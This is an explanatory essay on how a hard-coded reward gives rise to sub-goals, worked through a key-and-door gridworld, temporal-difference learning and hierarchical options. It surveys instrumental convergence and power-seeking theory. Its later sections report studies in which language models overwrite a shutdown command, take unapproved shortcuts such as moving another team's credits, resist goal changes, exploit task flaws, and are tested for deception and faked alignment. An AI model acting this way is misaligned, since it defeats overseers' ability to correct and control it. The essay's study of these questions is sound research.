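# Can a Fixed Reward Produce Stable Sub-goals? Learned Sub-goals and Reward Shaping

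## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) that the designer of a task typically fixes the reward in advance. A chess program, for example, may receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It receives nothing for taking the opponent's queen, but taking the queen often leads to a win, so a program that learns to win will usually learn to take queens. A sub-goal is an intermediate state or condition that an agent pursues in this way. It remains unclear whether a fixed reward can produce sub-goals that last, and whether those sub-goals continue to serve the purpose behind the reward.

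Suppose designers reward a robot only for leaving a building. A locked door blocks the exit, and the key is in the opposite direction. After enough attempts, the robot always gets the key first, although nobody rewarded it for doing so. It may now have a goal of getting keys, or it may have only the goal of leaving and get the key as a step towards that. An observer couldn't tell which while the door was kept locked, but the difference would matter if someone propped it open. The designers could also have rewarded the robot for picking up the key, which researchers call reward shaping. Whether that would have been equivalent is a closely related question.

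### The key-and-door world

A very small version of the building is enough to make the terms exact. It has four places in a line:

K (key) – S (start) – D (door) – E (exit)

The agent begins at S and has two actions, left and right. It picks up the key when it enters K and keeps it. The door opens only if the agent has the key. Entering E earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete attempt), after which the agent starts again at S with the key back at K. No other step earns a reward.

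| Where the agent is | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| S, without the key | enters K and picks up the key | stays at S, because the door is shut |
| K, with the key | stays at K | returns to S with the key |
| S, with the key | returns to K | enters D |
| D, with the key | returns to S | enters E, reward 1, episode ends |

Each row of the table is a state, a description of the agent's situation that includes everything about the past that affects what can happen next. The state has to record whether the agent has the key as well as where it is, because an agent at S can walk out only with the key. Counting E, which ends the episode, the world has five states. Researchers call this kind of world a Markov decision process.

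A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy here is to go left from S without the key and right everywhere else. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The step into E gets 1, and every other step gets 0, including the one that picks up the key. The reward is hard-coded, meaning the designers set it before training and nothing the agent learns changes it.

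What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which is 0.9 throughout the example. The shortest way out takes four moves (left, right, right, right), so the reward of 1 comes on the fourth step and the return at the start is 0.9³, or 0.729. An agent that wastes two moves gets 0.9⁵, about 0.59. The reward function has no penalty for extra moves, so the lower return comes entirely from the discount.

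The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Entering K has a reward of zero, but K can still have a high value because an agent that holds the key and knows the way is three moves from the exit. The designers supply the rewards, while the agent usually has to estimate the values from experience.

Agents also differ in what they store. A model-free agent stores values or habits, such as "at S without the key, left has worked best", and acts on them without predicting what comes next. A model-based agent stores a model of how the world works (left leads to the key, the key opens the door, the exit gives a reward of 1) and uses it to plan a route. In the unchanged building, both agents fetch the key. If someone removes the door, the model-based agent can change its route as soon as its model is up to date. The model-free agent has to act in the changed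 building, perhaps many times, before its stored values shift.

### Three meanings of "the agent's goal"

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word "goal" in more than one way. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) contrasts the technical use, in which the goal is to maximise return, with a long-standing looser use for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. Getting the key is a goal in the looser sense. To ask whether the agent "has" this goal, we need to distinguish what the reward function scores, what the agent's behaviour appears to pursue, and what the agent represents internally and uses to guide its choices.

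The scored goal is the simplest. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the reward function represents the agent's goal in a Markov decision process. This is based on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that pursuing a goal amounts to maximising accumulated reward. Abel and Ho add that the reward values matter only for how they rank policies. A reward of 7 at the exit would set the same task as a reward of 1, because the same policies would rank best.

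Abel and Ho report a theorem about the limits of reward functions that depend only on the present state. For any finite world of this type, there is some way to sort an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones for which none of these functions scores every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. This limit does not affect a designer who only wants the robot out quickly, but it is a reason not to equate the scored goal with everything a designer might want.

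Under this definition, the agent's goal is E. Getting the key earns no reward, and training cannot add a goal of getting keys. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes a different kind of agent, which sets its own rewards by choosing a goal state and receiving a reward of 1 only on reaching it. That agent could choose "at K, with the key". *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "subjective goal" when the preferences belong to the agent rather than to an outside designer. An agent with a hard-coded reward has no subjective goals in this sense, so if it acquires a goal of getting keys, that goal must lie outside the reward function.

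One way to identify an agent's goals is from its behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. Under this definition, a mouse in a maze is seeking cheese if it keeps moving towards the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

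In the key-and-door world, several suppositions predict the agent's moves equally well. "It is trying to leave", "it is trying to get a key and then leave", and "it likes keys, and leaves once there are none left to collect" all predict left, right, right, right. Every route to E passes through K, so the three suppositions never make different predictions during training. Rajcic and Søgaard find the same difficulty with the mouse, whose goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that attributing a goal to a system shows only how well a formal model fits it.

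That conclusion looks too strong for a world this small, because an experimenter can rearrange it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did so with a similar grid in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole map as text and chose one move at a time. With a locked door in the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. After the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. In another layout, with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

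These figures show how to test for an apparent goal. They are weak evidence about what a fixed reward produces, because Arghal and colleagues prompted the model rather than training it to reach the goal square. The model may have already learned to associate keys with progress from the text it was trained on.

Even a clean result would leave some ambiguity. Suppose an agent that trained in the key-and-door world still goes left after someone removes the door. It may value keys, or it may be following a stored habit that has nothing to do with keys themselves. Its description of the state may also leave out doors, so that it cannot tell the two buildings apart. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent observes everything, maximises perfectly and generalises perfectly, and the experimenter can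 design the environments. They doubt that these strong assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

This is why what is inside the agent matters. Abel and Ho treat goals as representations that steer behaviour rationally and combine with other knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. A habit does not adjust in this way. Psychologists distinguish goals from habits with the devaluation test, in which they remove an outcome's value and watch whether the animal still pursues the steps towards it. In Abel and Ho's example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat stops running to the old spot after very little retraining, that is evidence of a goal. By this standard, the agent has a sub-goal of getting the key only if something inside it represents having the key, guides its choices, and responds to new information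 about what the key is good for.

*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) formalizes such a representation by defining a goal as a compact code that identifies the goal, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For the key, the pair would be a code for "holding the key" and a function that returns 1 once the agent holds it. The agent in the key-and-door world is not given such a pair, and whether training can produce something equivalent is an empirical question.

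Amir and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning practice often uses a much looser convention, treating states with high reward as end goals and states with high value as sub-goals. This may count too many states as sub-goals. Under the best policy, value rises with every step towards the exit, so it is higher at the door than at the key. The convention therefore makes every state along the way a sub-goal and does not single out the key.

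Looking inside the agent also has difficulties. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this information. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but the agent may not use everything a probe can read. Rajcic and Søgaard would add that the problem of the mouse's cheese also applies to probes, because a probe has to distinguish one goal from a slightly more specific one.

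### Ends and means

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it leads to something else. Byrnes (2022, revised 2026) illustrates the distinction in *The technical alignment problem* with the wish to stay alive. One person wants to live as long as possible because life is wonderful. Another is old, sick and exhausted but refuses to die before finishing a novel. Survival is a terminal goal for the first person and an instrumental goal for the second, but both will take their medicine while the novel is unfinished.

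Likewise, an agent that pursues the key instrumentally should walk past it once the door is gone, while an agent that pursues it terminally will still collect it. An agent that turns left out of habit fits neither description, since it is not pursuing the key. An agent can also pursue something both ways at once, as people plausibly do with knowledge or influence.

### The question in three parts

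The question of whether a fixed reward can produce a stable sub-goal contains three smaller questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

The first question is whether a sub-goal forms at all. An agent that reliably goes to K has learned the route, but it may not have anything internal that counts as a sub-goal.

If a sub-goal does form, it could still fade with more training, in a new building, or after a change in the key's value. A lasting sub-goal is not always desirable, since an agent in a building with no door does better if it stops seeking keys.

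A sub-goal can persist after it stops serving the objective. For example, an agent that learned to collect keys to open doors may keep collecting them in a building where the doors are already open.

"The objective" can mean either the reward as written or what the designers wanted when they wrote it. Suppose they wanted the robot outside and the key back on its hook for the next user. The reward function gives 1 for entering E, regardless of where the key ends up. A robot that carries the key out of the building receives the full return, so its sub-goal fully serves the written reward but defeats part of the designers' purpose. Conversely, if the sensor at the exit fails, a robot that returns the key and leaves has done what the designers wanted but receives no reward.

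Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of alignment in hypothetical future systems with brain-like learning. Outer alignment is agreement between the designers' intentions and the reward function. Inner alignment is agreement between the reward function and the agent's learned values. A robot that walks off with the key shows a failure of outer alignment, and one that values keys for themselves has a failure of inner alignment, even if the reward function is exactly what its designers intended. Value learning aims to narrow the gap between intention and reward by treating the objective as unknown and inferring it from people. With a hard-coded reward, the designers have to close that gap before training begins.

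## How a fixed reward makes intermediate steps valuable

In the key-and-door world, only the step into E earns a reward, yet a trained agent begins by walking away from E. It does this because the value of the exit has spread back, one state at a time, to the states that lead there. This can happen through temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects its value estimates after every step.

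The rule follows from the definition of the return. Every term after the first in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … contains a factor of γ, so the return equals r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …), and the part in brackets is the return from the next state. If the agent's estimates are correct, the value of a state therefore equals, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. When the two sides differ, the agent has an error to correct:

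δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward for the step. The difference δ (delta) is the temporal-difference error. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. The value of E is 0, because no reward follows the end of an episode.

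### Value spreads back from the exit

Suppose all the estimates start at 0, the agent corrects each error in full (α = 1), and it happens to take the shortest route in every episode. Its estimates then change as follows.

| After episode | S, without the key | K, with the key | S, with the key | D, with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
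| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the agent learns nothing from its first three steps, because the rewards and the estimates are all 0. The step from D to E has an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of D rises to 1. In the second episode, the agent steps from S with the key to D, which it now values at 1, so the value of S with the key rises to 0.9. The value of K rises in the third episode, and the value of the start rises in the fourth. After that, every error on the route is 0 and the values stop changing. With a learning rate of 0.5, learning is slower (after four episodes the start has a value of only 0.05), but the estimates approach the same final values.

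The step from S to K raises the value from 0.729 to 0.81, even though it moves the agent from two squares away from the exit to three. An agent that measured progress by distance to the exit would count this step as a mistake.

The effect of the key is clearest at S, where the agent can stand with or without it. The value there is 0.9 with the key and 0.729 without it, so holding the key is worth 0.171, although no reward depends on having it. The whole difference comes from the two moves needed to fetch the key and return, which multiply the value by 0.9². If someone propped the door open, S would have a value of 0.9 either way, and holding the key would add no value.

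The key gains value even before the agent has learned the shortest route. For an agent that chooses left or right by tossing a fair coin, the correct values are about 0.351 at the start, 0.429 at K, 0.524 at S with the key and 0.736 at D, so having the key at S adds 0.173. If the agent then picks the action with the higher return in each state, it goes left at the start and right everywhere else, which is the best policy. The agent can't begin to learn these values until it finds the exit by accident at least once. That happens quickly in a four-place corridor, but it might take a very long time in a large building.

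While the values are still spreading, an unrewarded step can have a positive error. In the fourth episode of the table, the step into K has an error of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and the agent updates its estimate just as it would after a reward of that size. A later section examines this resemblance to reward shaping.

### How a planner finds the key

A model-based agent can identify the same sub-goal without spreading values through repeated attempts. It starts from the goal and works backward. To enter E, it has to be at D. To enter D, it has to be at S with the key. It doesn't have the key, which is at K, one step to the left. The plan is therefore to get the key, return and leave.

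In this case the agent explicitly represents "have the key" as a condition it has to meet, because the door is shut. If it learns that the door is open, its reasoning no longer leads to the key, and its next plan leaves out the sub-goal.

Many agents combine the two methods, planning a few steps ahead and using learned values to judge where those steps lead. Byrnes thinks human motivation works roughly like this, and illustrates it with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. He presents this as his own view, not settled neuroscience.

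In his account, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to certain tastes. The genes that build these circuits contain nothing about prinsesstårta. The cortex learns a model of the world, which comes to include the idea of eating this cake. The first bite is better than the brain's learned predictors had forecast, so the innate circuits send a correction, and from then on the thought of eating the cake has a positive value. A fixed response to taste has produced a preference about something in the learned model.

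Planning builds on that preference. An idle thought about the cake often comes before a plan to get some, and a plan often comes before a bite. Temporal-difference learning can therefore give a little value to the idle thought, more to a workable plan and most to lifting the fork to eat. Thoughts with higher value tend to displace those with lower value, so the person moves from thinking about cake to calling the bakery. Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this step. The call may not be pleasant. He describes someone who feels sick at the thought of food but still orders a cake for next week.

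Byrnes also claims that brain algorithms have no deep distinction between instrumental and final preferences. His example is checking Twitter on a new smartphone. At first he took the phone out only because he planned to look at Twitter. After enough repetitions, taking it out had become valuable in itself, and he would do it without knowing why. His brain then treated that value like the value of anything else he wanted for its own sake.

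The table of values above has the same property. It stores 0.81 at K with no record that this value came from the exit, so the value alone doesn't distinguish a means from an end. In a planner, by contrast, the reason for getting the key is part of the plan. Byrnes suggests that the designers of a brain-like AI might be able to add labels that trace each preference to its origin.

### Is a valuable state already a sub-goal?

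Under the convention that Amir and colleagues describe, an intermediate state with a high value is a sub-goal, and there is a reasonable case for this. The agent heads toward high-value states from wherever it is. If someone moved a trained agent from S back to K halfway through an episode, it would set off for the door again without new training. The values also reflect how the world works, so there is a good reason that having the key ranks above not having it. If a sub-goal is just whatever steers an agent through the intermediate steps of a task, value seems to be enough.

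The opposing view is that the agent has to represent the sub-goal and organise its behaviour around it. Suppose the experimenter moves the key from K to the wall at S, beside the agent. An agent that stores only "at S without the key, go left" will still walk to K. An agent that represents "holding the key" as a sub-goal and knows where the key is will take it from the wall, even though both agents gave K the same value during training.

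Value alone also doesn't single out the key as a sub-goal, because the door has an even higher value. Some methods, described in the next section, take the further step of searching for bottlenecks, which are states that successful routes have to pass through, and building learned routines around them.

The stricter view is more useful here because it lets us predict what will happen when circumstances change. A table of values is enough to make the key instrumentally valuable, but not enough for the agent to be pursuing it as a key. The planner does pursue it, at least while the plan lasts. A neural network trained only on values falls between the two. It may have learned an internal feature for "has the key" that it uses in many situations, or it may have memorised responses to particular scenes, and we can't tell which from its output values.

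### Could one reward produce every ability?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the far more ambitious proposal that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. On this view, designers don't need a separate objective for perception, memory or planning, because an agent that gets better at earning a simple reward in a rich enough environment will have to develop them all.

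Their example is a squirrel whose reward comes from food. To keep eating, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places months later, and mislead other squirrels that might steal from it. Burying a nut means giving up food now, much as the step from S to K means walking away from the exit, but it gives the squirrel food for the winter. The squirrel doesn't need a separate reward for memory or deception, because both help it get food.

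The argument plausibly explains why sub-goals form, but it gives less reason to expect that a particular learner will find them. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need, and a squirrel inherits the results of very long evolution. Their hypothesis also concerns abilities that help earn the reward, so it gives no reason to expect a sub-goal to survive once it stops helping, or to serve any human purpose that the reward leaves out.

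Peter Vamplew and colleagues objected to the single number in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). Many tasks involve conflicting objectives, such as speed and safety, and a designer who combines them into one reward has to decide in advance how much each counts. Vamplew and colleagues prefer a list of rewards, one for each objective. An agent that keeps the objectives separate can adjust when their relative importance changes, while an agent that has learned only the combined score may have to learn again. They also consider a general agent that maximises one number too dangerous to build. Every choice does require some trade-off, as defenders of a single reward can answer, but the designers don't have to settle it before training.

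Byrnes disagreed for a different reason in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). He accepted that fixed rewards can produce complex behaviour but rejected the idea that one signal should train the whole system, because different parts of a brain-like agent may need different learning signals. For instance, a young bird's singing circuits should learn from how well it sang, while the circuits that choose between singing and looking for food should take account of hunger and danger. If one overall reward trained everything, a good song would count as a bad one whenever the bird happened to end up hungry. Using different signals also makes the agent's goals harder to predict, because the parts can work against each other.

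### Sub-goals that many rewards share

A key is useful only where there are locked doors, but some intermediate steps seem useful for almost any goal. An agent that has been switched off can't make progress on anything, and money or computing power would help with most projects. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) concluded from this that advanced agents with very different goals would tend to share certain sub-goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) notes that Omohundro called self-protection a "drive" of goal-directed systems, while Bostrom called self-preservation a convergent instrumental value. Bostrom also listed goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

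If the informal argument is right, designers can predict some of an agent's sub-goals without knowing its reward function. This would be convenient for the theory, but it would also be worrying because several of the predicted sub-goals could bring the agent into conflict with people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the informal argument with a theorem about Markov decision processes.

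A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent stands at a fork and can't turn back once it chooses a path. The left path leads to room A, and the right path leads to a landing from which the agent can enter room B or room C. Both paths take the same number of steps, only the rooms give rewards, and the agent stays permanently in the room it enters. If the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest reward. Going right is therefore optimal two times in three, because it leads to two of the three rooms.

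Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. Their formula is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the best achievable return from state s under a given reward function, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E is the average over reward functions. In this formula, rewards count from the present state onwards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward that the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the power of room A is 1/2, the average of one draw. The power of the landing is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

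The theorem doesn't depend on random rewards. Suppose the three rooms have rewards of 5, 1 and 0, in some order. There are six ways to assign them, and the 5 goes to A in two of these and to B or C in four. More generally, swapping the rewards of A and B pairs each assignment that favours the left path with one that favours the right. The right path is also best when C has the highest reward, so more assignments favour it overall. Turner and colleagues apply this kind of swap to larger environments, in which one branch contains a copy of everything in the other. When they write that "most" reward functions favour the branch with more options, they mean at least half of these rearrangements, not counting ties.

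The result applies to being switched off if shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to such a state. Turner and colleagues consider an agent with a ghost on its left and thousands of possible long-run outcomes in other directions. Under the game's fixed rules, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost. This result concerns agents that maximise their average reward in the very long run. The researchers' results for every discount factor require symmetries that few environments have.

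None of this determines what an agent will do under one known reward function. In the key-and-door world, the best policy fetches the key and then enters E because the designers put the only reward there, even though E offers no further options. Turner and colleagues also construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only one in three reward functions. A sub-goal can therefore be useful for many purposes without being the best next step for most of them.

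The theorem also assumes a finite world, an agent that observes the world's full state, and a policy that is already optimal. Real agents rarely meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking them at random. A chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

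### Useful is not the same as pursued

Bostrom inferred that agents would probably pursue the things that would help them achieve their goals. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether an agent should pursue something depends on what the pursuit would require, its risks and the alternatives. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to acquire resources or improve its own intelligence.

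Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a perfectly rational agent, Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. He asks whether Sia, when choosing among n actions, has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular one. The test is weak, since an action can pass it and still be unlikely. He finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

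The bias towards later choices that Gallow finds agrees with the case of the three rooms. The disagreement is mostly about whether more choices mean more power in the ordinary sense. More options take longer to consider and may cause resentment in others, and a choice between two rooms gives nobody control over anyone else. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. His finding about preserving desires is also open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. That question bears on the stability of sub-goals.

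Randomly chosen desires are a poor model of an agent with a hard-coded reward. Gallow notes that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to desire that task than other things, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument. When the reward is hard-coded, the question is whether that reward, in that environment, makes resources or survival useful enough to outweigh what the agent gives up to get them. Sometimes it clearly does, as when a robot whose battery lasts three moves can't complete the four-move route to the exit on one charge and so will learn to recharge.

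Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He distinguishes three claims: that power is useful, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says people often use arguments for the first claim to support the third.

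This criticism is stronger against the prediction of catastrophe than against ordinary sub-goals, because an agent can take a modest shortcut without seeking to take over the world. It also depends on the agent having competing values that restrain it. A language model may have learned some from human writing, but an agent whose only objective is a hard-coded reward for reaching E has none. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and cites its refusal on moral grounds as evidence that current models have such restraint. But a model's answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what it would do when given tools and a task.

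### Tests on language models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The title alludes to an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The paper introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Each task describes a situation in text. In one, the model manages a five-day project, a team member falls ill on the first day, and the model must write a progress report for a boss who may replace it.

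*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow one model through its training. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning than comparing different models, which may also differ in size, data and design. The model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, is a reasoning model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. It learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this last stage, an automatic check, such as a comparison with the correct answer to a maths problem, determines the reward, so the reward is close to hard-coded in the sense used here.

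Alparslan and colleagues gave all 76 tasks to 16 copies of the model. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental behaviour, and they counted scores of at least 0.5 as positive. The share of positive responses was 25.0% after the first stage and 38.2% after the second. During reinforcement learning it rose to 46.1% at step 200, then fell to 22.4% at step 800 and 11.8% in the finished model. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version only before and after reinforcement learning, and its share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%.

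The early rise is less informative than it looks, because most of it came before reinforcement learning began and a single task changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points. When a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses, its scores matched GPT-4o's on only 55% of them at step 200, compared with 88% for the finished model. The evidence for the overall decline is stronger. Thirteen tasks went from positive to negative between the first stage and the finished model, and only three went the other way. The paper gives two p-values for the same test of this change, 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the main text, but both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

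Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers provide little incentive to gain resources or avoid shutdown. That fits the account above, since nothing in training would make a state valuable if no path to the reward passes through it. But the tasks measure what a model writes, not what it pursues, so the decline could mean only that the model became less likely to express such reasoning. The researchers also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens (a few hundred words), which may be too short for a reasoning model to reach its answer.

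Some earlier findings seemed to suggest the opposite. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which models solving a series of maths problems were asked midway to let themselves be shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers at Palisade, an AI safety organisation, suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding could be partly responsible. This is plausible because a model that stops early solves fewer problems, but it remains a hypothesis. A later analysis attributed much of the behaviour to unclear instructions about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown.

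In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) reduced that ambiguity and observed actions instead of statements. They placed ten language models in simulated workplaces with files, tools and written policies. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, a budget shortfall threatened to slow down a cloud service, and the model had to prevent this. It could request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran each model three times on every task under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in total.

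The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Differences between the eight conditions help explain why the others did. When the official procedure could not succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. When the researchers permitted the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 points lower if it was useless than if it was useful. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the budget request was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

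One would expect this pattern from instrumental behaviour, and it resembles the test of removing the door to see whether an agent still wants the key. In 74 of the 83 shortcuts confirmed by a review of the records, the models had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they note that their benchmark doesn't reveal the models' underlying goals. A model may take credits because the task calls for them, without any lasting interest in acquiring resources.

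Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, also found low rates of power-seeking when models administered a simulated Linux computer. After they corrected for errors in the automated scoring, their estimates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. Their method detected every case when they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to a lack of sensitivity. They more often saw models exploit flaws in how a task was specified or resist changes to their goals. Like *Instrumental Choices*, this benchmark tests finished models without comparing them to copies from before reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of a fixed reward from that of everything else the models learned.

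## Sub-goals as separate parts of a learned agent

A table of values does not mark the key as a stage of the task. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is the study of agents with separate parts for separate stages, and some of these agents find the stages themselves. A common design uses options, learned routines that Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) defines an option as having three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a function that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The key-and-door task divides naturally into two options.

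| Part | "Fetch the key" | "Leave with the key" |
|---|---|---|
| Where it can start | S, without the key | any state with the key |
| Policy | go left | go right |
| When it stops | as soon as the agent has the key | on entering E |

The agent picks an option, follows that option's policy until the option ends, and then picks again. In this tiny world "fetch the key" lasts one move, but it would last fifty moves if the key were fifty squares away.

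The agent can also learn what each option leads to and plan with options as if they were single actions. "Fetch the key" gives no reward and ends at K after one step, so it multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.9. "Leave with the key" brings a reward of 1 on the third step after K, so its value at K is 0.81. Together they give the start a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, the same as temporal-difference learning gave it, but the planner looks ahead only twice instead of four times.

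An option is closer to a sub-goal in the strict sense than a stored value is, because its stopping condition records what the routine is meant to achieve. If someone moved the key to another room, the agent would have to learn a new route to it, but it could keep the stopping condition and all of "leave with the key". The starting condition gets less attention, and most discovery methods, including that of Bacon and colleagues, let every option start anywhere. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) begins with the same assumption, but its agent in effect learns where each option should start.

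### Managers and workers

A second design divides the agent into two levels. Every few steps, a higher-level policy (the manager) chooses a sub-goal, such as a position to reach, and a lower-level policy (the worker) chooses the individual moves. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) describe how the two are usually trained. The manager learns from the designers' reward, added up over the steps between its choices. The worker learns from a separate reward that increases as the agent gets closer to the sub-goal.

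In the key-and-door world, the manager might first choose K and then E. The designers' reward for reaching K is still 0, but the worker now gets a reward for reaching it. The designers hard-coded the formula for this reward, and the manager supplies the target. Getting the key has therefore become a goal with its own reward inside the agent, but only as long as the manager keeps choosing it.

### Three ways to find sub-goals

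Both designs need a way to choose which sub-goals are worth having. Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto (2001) proposed a method for discovering them automatically, which later researchers cite for the idea of using bottlenecks. In an open-plan building, routes to the exit would differ almost everywhere, but all of them would include picking up the key and passing through the door, so those two steps are the bottlenecks. The idea is of little use in the four-place corridor, which is so narrow that every state is a bottleneck.

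Bacon and colleagues object that methods based on sub-goals are hard to scale up, and that learning to reach a single sub-goal can take as much work as solving the entire task. The quickest way to a bottleneck can also be a bad one. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the next. The hallway between the rooms is a bottleneck, and the direct path to it crosses an area where every step has a reward of −1. An option trained only to reach the hallway quickly goes straight through that area, while the best policy for the whole task goes around it. Planning with this option was slower than planning with no options.

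Option-critic, the method that Bacon and colleagues introduced, avoids naming sub-goals. The designers choose only how many options the agent will have. Both the policies inside the options and their stopping conditions start out untrained, and the agent adjusts them to increase the return on the main task. For stopping, the adjustment depends on the difference

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

where Q(s, o) is the expected return if the agent continues with option o from state s, and V(s) is the expected return if it chooses an option afresh. If A is negative, the agent would do better to choose again, so the update makes the option more likely to stop in that state.

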